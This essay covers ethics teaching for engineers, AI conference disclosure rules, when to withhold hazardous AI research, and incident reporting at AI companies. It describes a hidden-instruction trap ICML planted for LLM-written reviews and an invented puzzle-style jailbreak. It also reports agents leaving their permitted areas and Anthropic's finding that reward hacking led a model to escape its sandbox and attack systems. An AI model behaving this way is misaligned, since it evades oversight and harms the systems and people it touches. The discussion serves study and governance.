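Cech and Finelli's course begins with a professional code of ethics, as much engineering ethics teaching does. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether reading the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body for computing, changes decisions. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios and asked how they would respond. The answers of participants who were first shown the code and told to consider it did not differ significantly from those of the others. Murphy-Hill said it is still admirable for the ACM to maintain a robust code (NC State University, 2018).

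The comparison with people who had not just read the code makes this a better test than most studies of ethics teaching. But it tested only the effect of a single reading shortly before a hypothetical decision, and with 168 participants it could have missed a small effect. It could not measure what years of discussing a code might do, or how an engineer might use one at work, such as by pointing to it when she refuses an instruction. The participants also had nothing to lose by giving the honourable answer, and a code might matter more, or even less, when that answer carries a risk.

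Knowing about real cases may work better. *Ethics in Decision Making* (2022), It Will Never Work in Theory's review of the experiment, reports that participants who knew a news story about an unethical practice were less likely to say they would engage in it. The sample was very small, and people who follow such stories may already be more scrupulous. But aviation's safety alerts also rely on accounts of what went wrong for someone else.

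### Practising disclosure

Students in these courses write mostly about other people's failures, but an engineer who reports a near miss often has to write about her own. That is harder, and she could practise it. The following exercise is a made-up example.

Two students on a machine-learning course train a program to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, and it classifies 96 per cent of the test images correctly. The day before the deadline, they discover that some patients have X-rays in both the training set and the test set, so the program may be recognising patients instead of the disease. When they put each patient's X-rays in only one set, the score drops to 74 per cent.

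The course rules let the students submit the lower score without losing marks if they attach a one-page incident report. In it, they write down what they expected, what happened and when they could first have noticed the problem. The 96 per cent was better than any published result they had read, but they were pleased and didn't ask why. Knowingly submitting the false score would count as misconduct, as it would in a just culture.

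Another pair of students reviews the report. They apply Johnston's test, decide that most of their classmates would have made the same mistake, and look for what made it easy. The course's script split the data by image instead of by patient, and the marking scheme gave credit only for accuracy. The lecturer must answer the review in writing. She corrects the script, changes the marking scheme and gives the anonymized report to the next year's class.

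Her answer is essential to the exercise because it lets students see a report change something. A department could also measure conduct by randomly assigning half its laboratory groups to the exercise, warning every student that some later assignments will contain deliberate faults, and recording which students report them. The setting would still differ greatly from a workplace, since a student who reports a fault doesn't risk her salary.

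### Crowded courses and unhelpful workplaces

Lecturers who object to all this usually cite a lack of time. They have few teaching hours, and colleagues and students press them to spend those hours on technical skills. Accredited American engineering programmes must cover professional and ethical responsibilities, but they can do so briefly. In interviews with more than 50 engineering lecturers, published in 2018 and described by The Conversation, over a quarter considered ethics and social impact to be outside "real" engineering. Frye and Streiner cite a reply from the Carnegie Foundation for the Advancement of Teaching, which suggests building professional responsibility into the aims of existing courses. The X-ray exercise would fit there, because machine-learning courses already have to teach students to keep test data separate from training data.

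Finding teachers would be harder. Frye and Streiner note that engineering instructors lack both training in ethics and support for teaching it. Harvard brings in philosophers, but analysing a dilemma is a different skill from investigating an accident. A computing department that wanted to teach accident investigation would probably have to borrow someone from aviation, medicine or industrial safety. Even willing students can find the subject uncomfortable. An interview study of 26 students at two programmes built around public welfare found that the students struggled to defend their identity as engineers and to justify the value of non-technical work.

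Cech and Finelli cite interviews by Tracey Adams in which nearly three-quarters of engineers had witnessed or been involved in an ethical dilemma during their careers. Many described pressure from employers who put output and profit first. Cech and Finelli also report research showing that most engineers don't know the law on whistleblowing and feel unprepared to act. Employers run their own ethics training, but Cech and Finelli say corporate interests push it towards avoiding lawsuits.

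Cech and her colleagues interviewed more than 60 master's students in electrical engineering and computer science. Most recognised that AI could be dangerous, but many said they did not feel equipped to respond to an unethical situation. One asked, "Do YOU know who I'm supposed to go to?" A lecturer can explain the general options, but the employer decides whether there is anyone to report to and what happens to those who report. For that reason, Cech and Finelli want better teaching to come with reliable reporting channels at work and more support for the engineers who use them.

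## What do AI conferences ask authors to disclose, and has it changed research?

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their work at large annual conferences. Three of the most selective are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Acceptance at one of them helps a researcher's career, so the organisers can require things that a code of ethics can only recommend.

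A conference can make a practice normal by requiring it at submission, having reviewers check it and penalising authors who ignore it. ICML did all of this in 2026 with a rule restricting how reviewers could use large language models. The organisers hid instructions in the papers they sent out, so that a language model writing the review would insert telltale wording. Most submissions must have an author who also serves as a reviewer, and Library Learning Space (2026) reports that ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2 per cent of submissions, because their authors had broken the rule while reviewing. The conferences' rules on disclosure have weaker checks and lighter penalties.

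### Sharing code

NeurIPS's disclosure requirements began with reproducibility, meaning whether someone else can get the same result from the same data and code. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) explains why the organisers were worried. An earlier attempt to replicate the results of 255 papers had succeeded for 63.5 per cent. The rate was 85 per cent when the original authors helped and 4 per cent when they did not reply. Authors who trusted their results may have been more willing to help, but the gap suggests that many papers left out something essential.

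In 2019 NeurIPS expected, but did not require, authors to submit code with accepted papers that presented experiments with a new algorithm. It also made authors complete a checklist on their methods and invited volunteers to reproduce accepted papers. Authors supplied code with 74.4 per cent of the final papers that year, up from less than half in 2018. Sharing code was becoming more common across the field, and Pineau and colleagues had no comparison group, so nobody can say how much of the rise the policy caused.

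Reviewers often did not check the code that came with papers. Authors initially said they had included code with about 40 per cent of submissions, and at least one reviewer confirmed this for 71.5 per cent of those papers. Reviewers reported 5,298 times that a paper came with code, but they had looked at the code in only 2,255 of those cases and found it useful in 1,315. Only 34 per cent of reviewers found the checklist answers useful. Some of the answers were also odd. For 87 per cent of papers, authors said they had clearly defined their measures and statistics, yet for 36 per cent they thought error bars did not apply to their results.

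Pineau and colleagues acknowledge that they have no conclusive evidence that research improved. They do show that authors shared more code, which at least gives others something to check.

### A paragraph about possible harms

In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact on society, both good and bad. The instructions were short and somewhat contradictory. The organisers told authors in one place that they would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, and in another that they might reject a paper on ethical grounds.

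*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) covers the statements from all 1,898 papers in the proceedings. They averaged 169 words. The shortest were just "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, was 4,337 words. About 10 per cent of authors effectively opted out, which the rules allowed for very theoretical work. The share was 25 per cent in theory and 2 per cent in applications. The average statement used synonyms of "positive" 4.6 times and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. It used synonyms of "strength" 1.3 times and synonyms of "limitation" 0.6 times. These counts are a crude measure, since "positive" and "negative" also have technical meanings in machine learning.

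Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) analysed 300 NeurIPS statements in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*. Some authors named a broad field, such as crowdsourcing, without explaining how their work would affect it. Others wrote that consequences would depend on the application and were therefore hard to discuss. Some listed only benefits, although NeurIPS had asked for harms as well. A few did much better, including a group that worked through what its method could mean for parole decisions.

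Nanayakkara and colleagues also cite a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted to the conference. Respondents tended to find the statement a burden, though the majority had spent less than two hours on it. Authors had little reason to spend longer, because the reviewers who read their statements also scored their papers, and admitting possible harm was a risk they could avoid by writing something bland. The FAA's first reporting programme for pilots had the same weakness.

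NeurIPS dropped the compulsory section after a year and replaced it with a longer checklist, which included a question on whether authors had discussed negative impacts. The new organisers said authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. NeurIPS also promised to tell reviewers to reward authors for being open about limitations and harms. Ashurst and colleagues thought it was too early to judge impact statements a failure, because 2020 was the first attempt and authors had few examples to follow.

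### The rules in 2026

The two conferences have since adopted different requirements. The table shows the main ones, from the 2026 NeurIPS handbook and ICML's author instructions.

| | NeurIPS 2026 | ICML 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible harms | Authors answer a checklist and should consider negative impacts, but need no separate section | Authors must write an impact statement, but may use a stock sentence |
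| Code | Encouraged | Encouraged, and its availability counts in decisions |
| Ethics reviewers | They advise; the programme chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds in extreme cases | The same |
| What readers see with an accepted paper | Reviews and discussion, but the ethics review only if the authors choose | Reviews, discussion and the manuscript as first submitted |

NeurIPS rejects papers without the checklist before any reviewer reads them, but it tells reviewers that answering "no" to some questions is typically not a reason to reject a paper. Authors therefore have to answer, and they can usually be honest without hurting their chances of acceptance, though a careless answer won't hurt them either unless a reviewer notices it. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) describes software the conference tried out that year to help with careless answers.

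ICML offers authors a stock sentence saying that their work may have many consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". It encourages authors to think before using the sentence, and warns that it will be visible if a reviewer later flags the paper. ICML's *Research Ethics* adds that authors need not comprehensively address speculative or unforeseeable uses of general-purpose methods. It would be unfair to expect the inventor of a faster training algorithm to predict everything that people might train with it. But the most capable AI models are built from general-purpose methods, so the exemption could cover much of the research that matters most to people worried about those models.

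ICML and NeurIPS both publish much of the review process. ICML releases the original manuscript to improve accountability, so readers can see what changed in the final version. NeurIPS automatically publishes ordinary reviews of accepted papers but lets authors keep the ethics review private, to limit their exposure. It also requires authors to disclose who funded the work and any financial relationships from the previous three years that might seem to have influenced it. EMNLP, a conference on language processing, began publishing authors' checklist answers in 2025. According to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*, the organisers hoped authors would think harder about answers their colleagues could read.

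### What authors do after an ethics flag

A reviewer who sees an ethical problem can flag the paper, and specialists may then suggest changes. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to flagged papers. The study used ICLR because the conference publishes every submission and its reviews, even when the paper is rejected. Between 2022 and 2026, reviewers flagged 2,498 submissions, of which 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. The researchers searched for later versions of those papers, confirmed 446 by reading them, and compared the criticised part of each paper in the submitted and later versions.

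Authors made no visible change related to the concern in 217 cases. In another 153, they mainly changed the wording, for example by adding a discussion of harms. They changed methods or procedures in only 76 papers, or 17 per cent, for example by adding safety tests, removing identifiers or getting a review by an ethics board.

Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. Usually only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, so the authors could reasonably hope that nobody would raise it next time. Reviewers do differ in their judgements. In a 2014 NeurIPS experiment that Pineau and colleagues describe, two groups independently judged the same papers and disagreed about 57 per cent of those accepted.

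Three authors agreed to interviews. One had removed a criticised part of the work but described peer review as "an editorial process". Another compared it to a coin flip. They saw the reviews as advice on getting published and did not think reviewers should redirect their research.

The 17 per cent figure could overstate or understate the effect of flags. Some authors would have changed their methods anyway, and the study had no comparison group of unflagged papers to show how many. But it also leaves out authors who abandoned a project because of a flag, and those whose papers ICLR accepted. Some flags were probably mistaken, and authors could reasonably ignore those. Still, most of the authors who tried again evidently didn't think they had to change the research.

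Nishi and colleagues want authors who resubmit a paper to disclose earlier ethics flags confidentially, and to say whether they changed the research or dispute the concern. NeurIPS tells reviewers not to look for a paper's previous reviews, because doing so might reveal who wrote the paper. Under the proposal, an independent ethics reviewer would examine the concern without showing the earlier review to the people judging the paper. An author whose work was flagged by mistake would have to answer the concern again, but the earlier flag would not count as a verdict against her.

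### Review before the work starts

Researchers have usually finished collecting their data by the time a conference reviewer objects to how they did it. Stanford University therefore reviews AI research proposals when researchers apply for funding. *ESR* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2021) describes this Ethics and Society Review, in which a panel from across the campus comments on each proposal. Researchers cannot receive the grant until they complete the review. If the panel is worried about consent, applicants can change their plans before recruiting participants.

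Many funders already ask about the impact of research, but mostly about its benefits. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, point out that applicants have little incentive to name harms when the criteria refer to public benefit and the needs of society. The Stanford panel gives applicants a reason to name harms, because they must satisfy the panel before they receive funding.

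The panel handled 41 proposals in its first year, and 58 per cent of the researchers surveyed said that it had influenced the design of their project. This figure is not directly comparable with the 17 per cent, because Nishi and colleagues looked for changes in papers, while the Stanford figure depends on what researchers said about a process that controlled their funding. Comparing the original proposals with the research that followed would be a fairer test. The review also has no power over companies that pay for their own research.

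### Registering a study in advance

Researchers can also use *advance registration*, in which they file a public record of the question, the method and the main outcome they will measure before they start a study. They then cannot quietly switch to a more flattering outcome, and readers can ask about a registered study that was never published.

The best-known evidence comes from medicine. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later (8 per cent). The American trial registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. One plausible explanation for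 the drop is that registration stopped researchers from choosing which outcome to emphasise after seeing the data.

But nobody assigned trials to registration at random, and other things changed over the same years. Patients in later trials may have had better ordinary care, which would leave less for a new drug to improve. Researchers may also have tested the most promising treatments first. The drop is large enough to take seriously, but a before-and-after comparison of 55 trials cannot show how much of it registration caused.

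Suppose an AI team uses six sets of questions to test a training method meant to make a chatbot more honest. The chatbot improves on two sets, stays the same on three and gets worse on one. If the team publishes only the two successes, readers will think the method works. But if the team registered all six tests beforehand, readers will ask about the other four.

A machine-learning team could cheat more easily than a drug company, though, because it can run a test overnight and register it in the morning if it likes the result. A large heart trial takes years and involves many patients and doctors, so it would be hard to run secretly and register afterwards. A registry for AI would work better if teams also kept records of their experiments that they could not alter later. Teams also need somewhere to publish failed tests. NeurIPS now has a category for negative results, although it expects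 the bar for those papers to be high.

### Standards for safety research

Safety researchers have a particular reason to adopt such practices. Someone who claims that a model can write good software needs to show it succeeding. Someone who claims that a model will never help a user build a weapon has to rule out failures that she may not have thought of. Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University argues that average scores are poor evidence for such a claim, because the rare failures are what matter. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes eight principles for researchers:

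- Register hypotheses in advance, and release code, data and models before publication, except where they are hazardous.
- Report failures as well as successes, disclose funding and conflicts of interest, and keep records that show any tampering.
- Make claims only as strong as the evidence for them.
- Give others what they need to repeat the work, and have at least one independent team try to refute any major safety claim.
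- Maintain datasets, tests and models so that others can find and use them.
- Publish critics' attempts to break a result alongside it, and reward people who find flaws.
- Keep an up-to-date register of what remains uncertain.
- Look for bias, and label speculation as speculation.

Navaie pairs his exception for hazardous material with a graded scale of disclosure. Under the last principle, he also recommends appointing devil's advocates. This looks like one of the weaker ideas, since Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which colleagues paid devil's advocates little attention. The demand for an independent attempt at refutation is much stronger, because outsiders can repeat a test without having to persuade anyone on the original team.

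To find out how far current work falls short, Navaie examined ten papers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. Nine substantively discussed limitations or remaining risk, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack on its central claim.

Navaie coded all ten papers himself, so no second person could catch his mistakes. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of papers with independent verification runs from 0 to 27.8 per cent. He argues that the practice is uncommon even at the upper end. His argument assumes that the ten papers are representative, and the interval does not account for coding errors. His measure also makes a low figure likely, because other teams usually replicate a study after its publication, when the original paper can no longer cite them.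 Searching later work for replications of each paper would be better. Navaie is working on a larger study of at least 30 papers with two coders, and he calls the pilot only indicative.

He has also tested whether people can apply his principles consistently. In a separate audit of eight papers, coders reached a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The scoring system seems usable, but nobody has yet shown that it improves research. A researcher who was alone in adopting the principles would take longer to publish than rivals. A conference could remove that disadvantage by applying the same rules to every author.

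NeurIPS has tried an inexpensive way to verify research independently. In its 2019 challenge, people from 73 institutions, many of them students doing a course project, signed up to reproduce 173 accepted papers and published their reports. Pineau and colleagues acknowledge that some experiments need more computing power than most researchers have, although other teams reproduced two famous examples, the game-playing system AlphaGo and the language model BERT, within months. Students also cannot repeat a safety test without access to the model, and Navaie finds the worst secrecy at companies, which hold the most capable systems.

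## When should AI researchers hold results back?

Navaie's rule of early release lets researchers withhold hazardous material, but this exception could defeat the rule if they alone decide what counts as hazardous. The exception is still justified, partly because nobody can take back a published result. Someone who wants to misuse it needs only one unprotected victim, while defenders may have to protect everyone. The author also gets credit for publishing, even though strangers usually suffer the harm. If no defence exists yet, publication gives attackers a method before anyone else can act on the warning.

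The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. The obvious kind is a *data hazard*, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An *idea hazard* can arise without such details. For example, when competent teams learn that someone has built a nuclear bomb, they can infer that the attempt is worth making. An *attention hazard* arises when experts publicly discuss the most harmful methods, which saves a person who wants to do harm from searching through countless options. This can happen even if every fact is already in a library, so researchers can't dismiss the problem because the information is public.

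Bostrom thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as though it did not exist. Clumsy suppression can backfire, as when the British government tried to ban the rather dull memoir *Spycatcher* and made it a bestseller. Restrictions on information have also often served special interests. He suggests that perhaps the best argument for uncompromising openness is that honest reporting is a fragile habit that convenient exceptions could destroy. That argument applies directly to safety culture, because an engineer who would rather not report a problem can give the respectable excuse that disclosing it might be dangerous.

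### Who gains more, attackers or defenders?

Bostrom lists ways information can do harm but does not weigh them against the benefits. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe (2020) tried to weigh the two for one kind of harm, deliberate misuse, by asking whether publishing a result helps attackers or defenders more.

Publishing a result helps attackers most when they are skilled enough to use it but not to discover it. A paper's central insight mainly helps experts, while working code helps people who couldn't have written it. Trained weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, help people who can't afford to train a model. How much publication helps defenders depends on whether they already knew about the danger, whether a fix exists and how easily everyone can adopt it.

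On these criteria, openness works well for flaws in ordinary software. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and it removes the flaw completely and installs automatically. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves, so secrecy offers little protection. Physical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. Locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility, and the only complete remedy was to replace each building's master-key system.

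Shevlane and Dafoe think that much AI misuse resembles the locks, because it exploits how people live rather than flaws in software. For example, criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is useful and hard to give up. Software that detects fakes may not help enough. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, and a detector for its articles. When the team discarded the articles that the detector caught, the rest were harder to detect.

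Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They reason from examples and have no count of how often publication helps or harms security. They also leave out other benefits of openness, including letting outsiders see what laboratories are doing. By their own criteria, some AI flaws resemble software flaws. For example, if a trick defeats the safeguards of a chatbot that runs on one company's servers, the company can block it for every user at once. But if the model's weights are public, nobody can fix the copies people have already downloaded.

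Researchers often argue that they may as well publish because another group soon will. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument because every group could make it. They want researchers to ask what they would like the whole field to do.

### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible English. The company withheld the trained weights of the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news, product reviews and comments. Borrowing a term from computer security, it called the plan "an experiment in responsible disclosure". It then released the larger versions in stages, ending with the largest in November 2019.

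Critics borrowed their arguments from computer security too. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, first objected that such models were not dangerous. When his team later published a model in full, he accepted the danger but argued that researchers needed access to build defences. Grover's developers also thought the best way to prepare for an attack was to study it. They published their code and let researchers request the larger weights by email, then released those weights to everyone several months later.

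Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of GPT-2 to show that holding back the original was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, pointed out that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing them.

The students showed that delay could not keep the model from capable programmers. But their demonstration is little evidence about people who lacked the skill or money to do the same, and those people could use the students' copy once it was online. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That could mean that the model was fairly harmless, that the delay helped, or that nobody noticed the misuse, so it is unclear from this episode whether OpenAI was right to wait. The episode does show that one laboratory can achieve little by waiting if other capable groups disagree with the decision.

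### Between full release and secrecy

Delaying publication is useful only if somebody uses the time, for example to build a detector or warn likely victims. A researcher can instead release sensitive material to vetted people, as Grover's developers did for a while. This allows independent checking, but whoever chooses them may favour well-known institutions over an unknown critic. Publishing conclusions without methods warns the public, but readers have to trust the author. It also leaves the idea hazard, because skilled attackers still learn what is possible.

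*Coordinated disclosure* gives a company a chance to fix a flaw before attackers hear about it. The researcher reports the flaw privately to the company, and they agree on a publication date. The company fixes the flaw, and the researcher then publishes the details so that others can check the fix and learn from the mistake. Without a deadline, the company could keep the flaw secret indefinitely and never fix it.

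A recent case shows the value of private reporting. Three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used one of Anthropic's models to break into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts in July 2026, according to a Reuters story in The Indian Express. They reached some of OpenAI's internal systems and shared their findings with the company, which thanked them and said it had taken steps against similar attacks.

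The method is harder to apply when a flaw affects models from several developers, because the researcher has to tell all of them and the slowest may delay the others. With imitated voices on the telephone, there is no company to tell, because nobody is in charge of how people recognise one another.

### Navaie's levels and a disputed case

Navaie turns these options into four levels of disclosure. He compares them to how drug companies keep their manufacturing methods secret but publish trial protocols and data on side effects, so that outsiders can check the evidence without learning how to make the drug.

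Suppose a university team finds that rewriting a forbidden request as a certain kind of puzzle makes chatbots answer it. The trick works in 70 of 100 attempts on two companies' chatbots and on an open model that anyone can download. The team could divide its material among the levels as follows.

| Level | What researchers release under Navaie's scheme | What the invented team releases |
|---|---|---|
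| 0: public | Code, data, tests, overall results and a summary of what is uncertain | The success rates and a description of the tests |
| 1: public with redactions | Public material without dangerous prompts, weights or attack details, and the reason for the gaps | The test code, without the step that rewrites requests |
| 2: controlled access | Sensitive material, for vetted outsiders who accept conditions | The working prompts, for two teams that will try to repeat the result |
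| 3: delayed release | The existence of a restriction and the reason for it now, and the material once the risk has fallen | The rewriting method, after 60 days |

The team can't approve these restrictions alone. Navaie requires a committee of at least three: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert on the subject. They have to complete a five-part form, and a missing part is a reason to refuse the restriction.

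The committee first describes who could misuse the trick, and decides that the main danger is would-be fraudsters who couldn't have found it themselves. It then estimates the likelihood and size of the harm, which it considers serious but not catastrophic. Next, it considers what could reduce the risk. The two companies can block the trick within weeks, so the team tells them immediately, along with the open model's developer. Finally, the committee records the disclosure levels and agrees to reconsider them in 60 days. A public log shows what kinds of material the team is withholding, at what level and until when, and the members sign it by name.

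After 60 days both companies have blocked the trick, and the committee releases the method. It keeps the working prompts restricted for another six months because copies of the open model are still vulnerable. A researcher elsewhere appeals, arguing that anyone who has read the method could write such prompts in an afternoon. Under Navaie's rules, a new committee must review the case, and at least half its members must have had no part in the first decision. The new committee agrees with the researcher and releases the prompts. The old copies of the open model remain unsafe, but their users can at least learn about the problem and test for it.

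This procedure would make secrecy easier to challenge, since outsiders could see who imposed a restriction and when it should end. But the public log could create an attention hazard by revealing to attackers that a working trick exists. The lead researcher also sits on the committee, even though she may want the publicity of a full release or find it convenient to withhold an awkward detail. At a company, the internal safety team may replace the outside expert where the knowledge is proprietary. Navaie does require a named external reviewer when the research claims to reduce the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failures, and a standing committee when the claim will be used to justify releasing a model. He presents the procedure as a proposal, and no one has tested whether it leads to better decisions.

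### Misuse, theft and commercial advantage

Navaie uses the same levels for hazardous material and for trade secrets, which is convenient but makes it easy to present one as the other. A developer may keep something secret because people could misuse it, rivals or foreign states might steal it, or it gives the company a commercial advantage. OpenAI cited both safety and competition in 2023 when it left the details of how it had built GPT-4 out of its technical report. Readers could not tell which details it withheld for which reason.

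Two questions help to tell whether a company is withholding information to protect its commercial advantage, prevent misuse or prevent theft. The first is whether the company would mind a competitor having the information, assuming the competitor guarded it just as well and used it just as responsibly. If so, the company is at least partly protecting its commercial advantage. The second is what a hostile stranger could do with the information. If the stranger could use it directly to hurt people, as with a working prompt for bypassing safeguards, the worry is misuse. If it would mainly help the stranger break in or copy the company's system, as with a map of its network, the worry is theft.

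Some information, such as the weights of a powerful model, raises all these concerns, because it is valuable to competitors, a target for thieves and dangerous if misused. But a developer that gives several reasons for withholding a document, or for removing passages from an outside evaluator's report, should be able to say which reason applies to which part. In the invented near miss, for example, an agent found a forgotten password in a log file. Once the company has deleted the password and closed the route to the database, publishing the story would not help a thief and would teach competitors only to check their own log files, so the company's only remaining reason to withhold it is embarrassment.

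### How real is the threat of theft?

Theft from AI companies happens. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology on behalf of China, The Indian Express reports.

In a more recent, unproven case, federal prosecutors in October 2026 charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, then an engineer at OpenAI, with planting a recording device in an executive conference room. The complaint alleges that he hid the device in toilet paper behind a television, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Prosecutors later alleged that his laptop held more than 160 hours of recordings, according to Antena 3's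 *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian report based on the Financial Times.

Alfozan is charged with illegally intercepting conversations, not with stealing trade secrets or spying. He has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyers describe him as an overly curious tinkerer. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting, quotes a defence motion saying that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to assume their investigation was complete. A judge released him on a $1 million bond in November, and his trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, according to *Former OpenAI engineer accused of planting a bug faces trial in January* (Constantin, 2026).

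OpenAI employees began warning the company's leaders and board about security before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, five people familiar with the matter told Reuters. Some came to think that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. Anyone with access to the company's main code repository could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. In 2023 an outsider broke into the company's systems and took details about GPT-4, whose construction OpenAI had declined to describe publicly. OpenAI says the intruder reached only Slack channels that were open to all staff.

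OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security, keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and now regularly reviews its internal tools. According to one of Reuters' sources, an executive moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026. The employees' accounts are anonymous and partly concern old practices, so they don't establish how secure the company is today. But they suggest that a company can keep most information about its models from the public and still guard it poorly.

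Tighter controls would make theft harder, but they could also make hazards harder to notice. An engineer who loses access to another team's code can't spot mistakes that the team may have missed. A company can reduce this risk by restricting what a thief would most want, such as weights and unreleased training methods, while keeping incident reports and safety test results open to all its staff. It would still need to share any working attack in those reports only with the people fixing it.

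## Which practices inside an AI company make problems visible?

Opening incident reports to all staff helps only if staff write them. In the early 1990s, Amy Edmondson joined Harvard researchers studying medication errors in hospitals. Trained investigators counted the errors, while she measured how well each nursing unit worked together. She expected the better units to make fewer mistakes, but *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) reports that, across eight units, investigators detected more errors where staff thought more highly of their nurse manager and their unit.

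In Edmondson's study of hospital units, the best units appeared to make more than ten times as many errors as the worst, according to CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior*. She asked a second researcher, who didn't know her findings, to interview and observe the staff. Nurses in the two units with the most recorded errors said that mistakes were natural and normal to document. A nurse in a stricter unit said her manager had made her feel like a misbehaving two-year-old, according to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*.

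Edmondson concluded that a detected error rate depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them, and that willingness may matter more when errors have serious consequences. The study covered only eight units, a very small sample. Nobody knew the true number of errors, so the open units may also have made more of them, but the interviews make her explanation more likely. She also found that the differences arose within the same hospital, in groups of roughly four to 20 people. An AI company could likewise have one team that reports freely and another that reports nothing, and its overall figures would not reveal this.

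### What a rising count of reports means

A rising number of reports can therefore mean that a company has become more honest or more dangerous. To tell which, managers need a separate estimate of how many events occurred. The hospital inspectors got theirs from patients' records, and an AI company can get one by reading a random sample of its agents' logs.

A manager who sees only staff reports cannot tell whether a rise in reports means that problems have become more common or that staff are reporting a larger share of them. Suppose staff report 6 cases of agents leaving their permitted area in March and 30 in September, while the company runs the same number of agents. Each month, reviewers from another team read a random sample of logs and estimate the total number of cases. If they estimate 60 in both months, staff have gone from reporting 10 per cent of cases to reporting half, and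 the agents behave no worse than before. If the estimate rises from 60 to 300, staff still report 10 per cent, and the agents leave their permitted area five times as often. Setting a target for the number of reports would make matters worse, because staff would hide events to keep the number down or file trivial ones to push it up.

Companies can also survey their staff about *safety climate*, the shared impression of how much priority safety gets. Several meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have compared such surveys with accident records. *Workplace Safety* (Christian et al., 2009) found that a group's safety climate was more strongly associated with accidents and injuries than any other factor it examined. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus et al., 2010) found that injuries predicted an organisation's later safety climate better than climate predicted later injuries,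 so a poor score may partly reflect accidents that have already happened. The part of safety climate that most robustly predicted injuries was workers' belief that management was committed to safety.

These surveys are worth running but are a weak test of whether an AI company is safe. The meta-analyses concern worker injuries, and BP's injury rates were improving before the Texas City explosion. Chang and Mark (2011), in *Moderating Effects of Learning Climate on the Impact of RN Staffing*, noted that little was known about how a learning climate reduces errors.

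### Reviews and near-miss logs

An AI company can sometimes investigate an accident by recreating a suspected cause and seeing what happens, whereas investigators in other fields usually have to infer causes from what remains. Anthropic did this after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during misconfigured security tests. Its staff suspected that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks, had contributed. Models can earn rewards on some badly designed tasks by cheating, which is called *reward hacking*.

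Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that researchers deliberately trained on 80 flawed environments, the settings in which a model practises its tasks. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, the isolated area meant to contain it, and attacked other simulated systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's released models, did not misbehave as much.

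The experiment is good evidence that reward hacking can lead to such behaviour, but it cannot show that reward hacking caused the real incidents. Anthropic names other likely causes. For example, testers had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access, so the models may have mistaken real systems for simulated ones.

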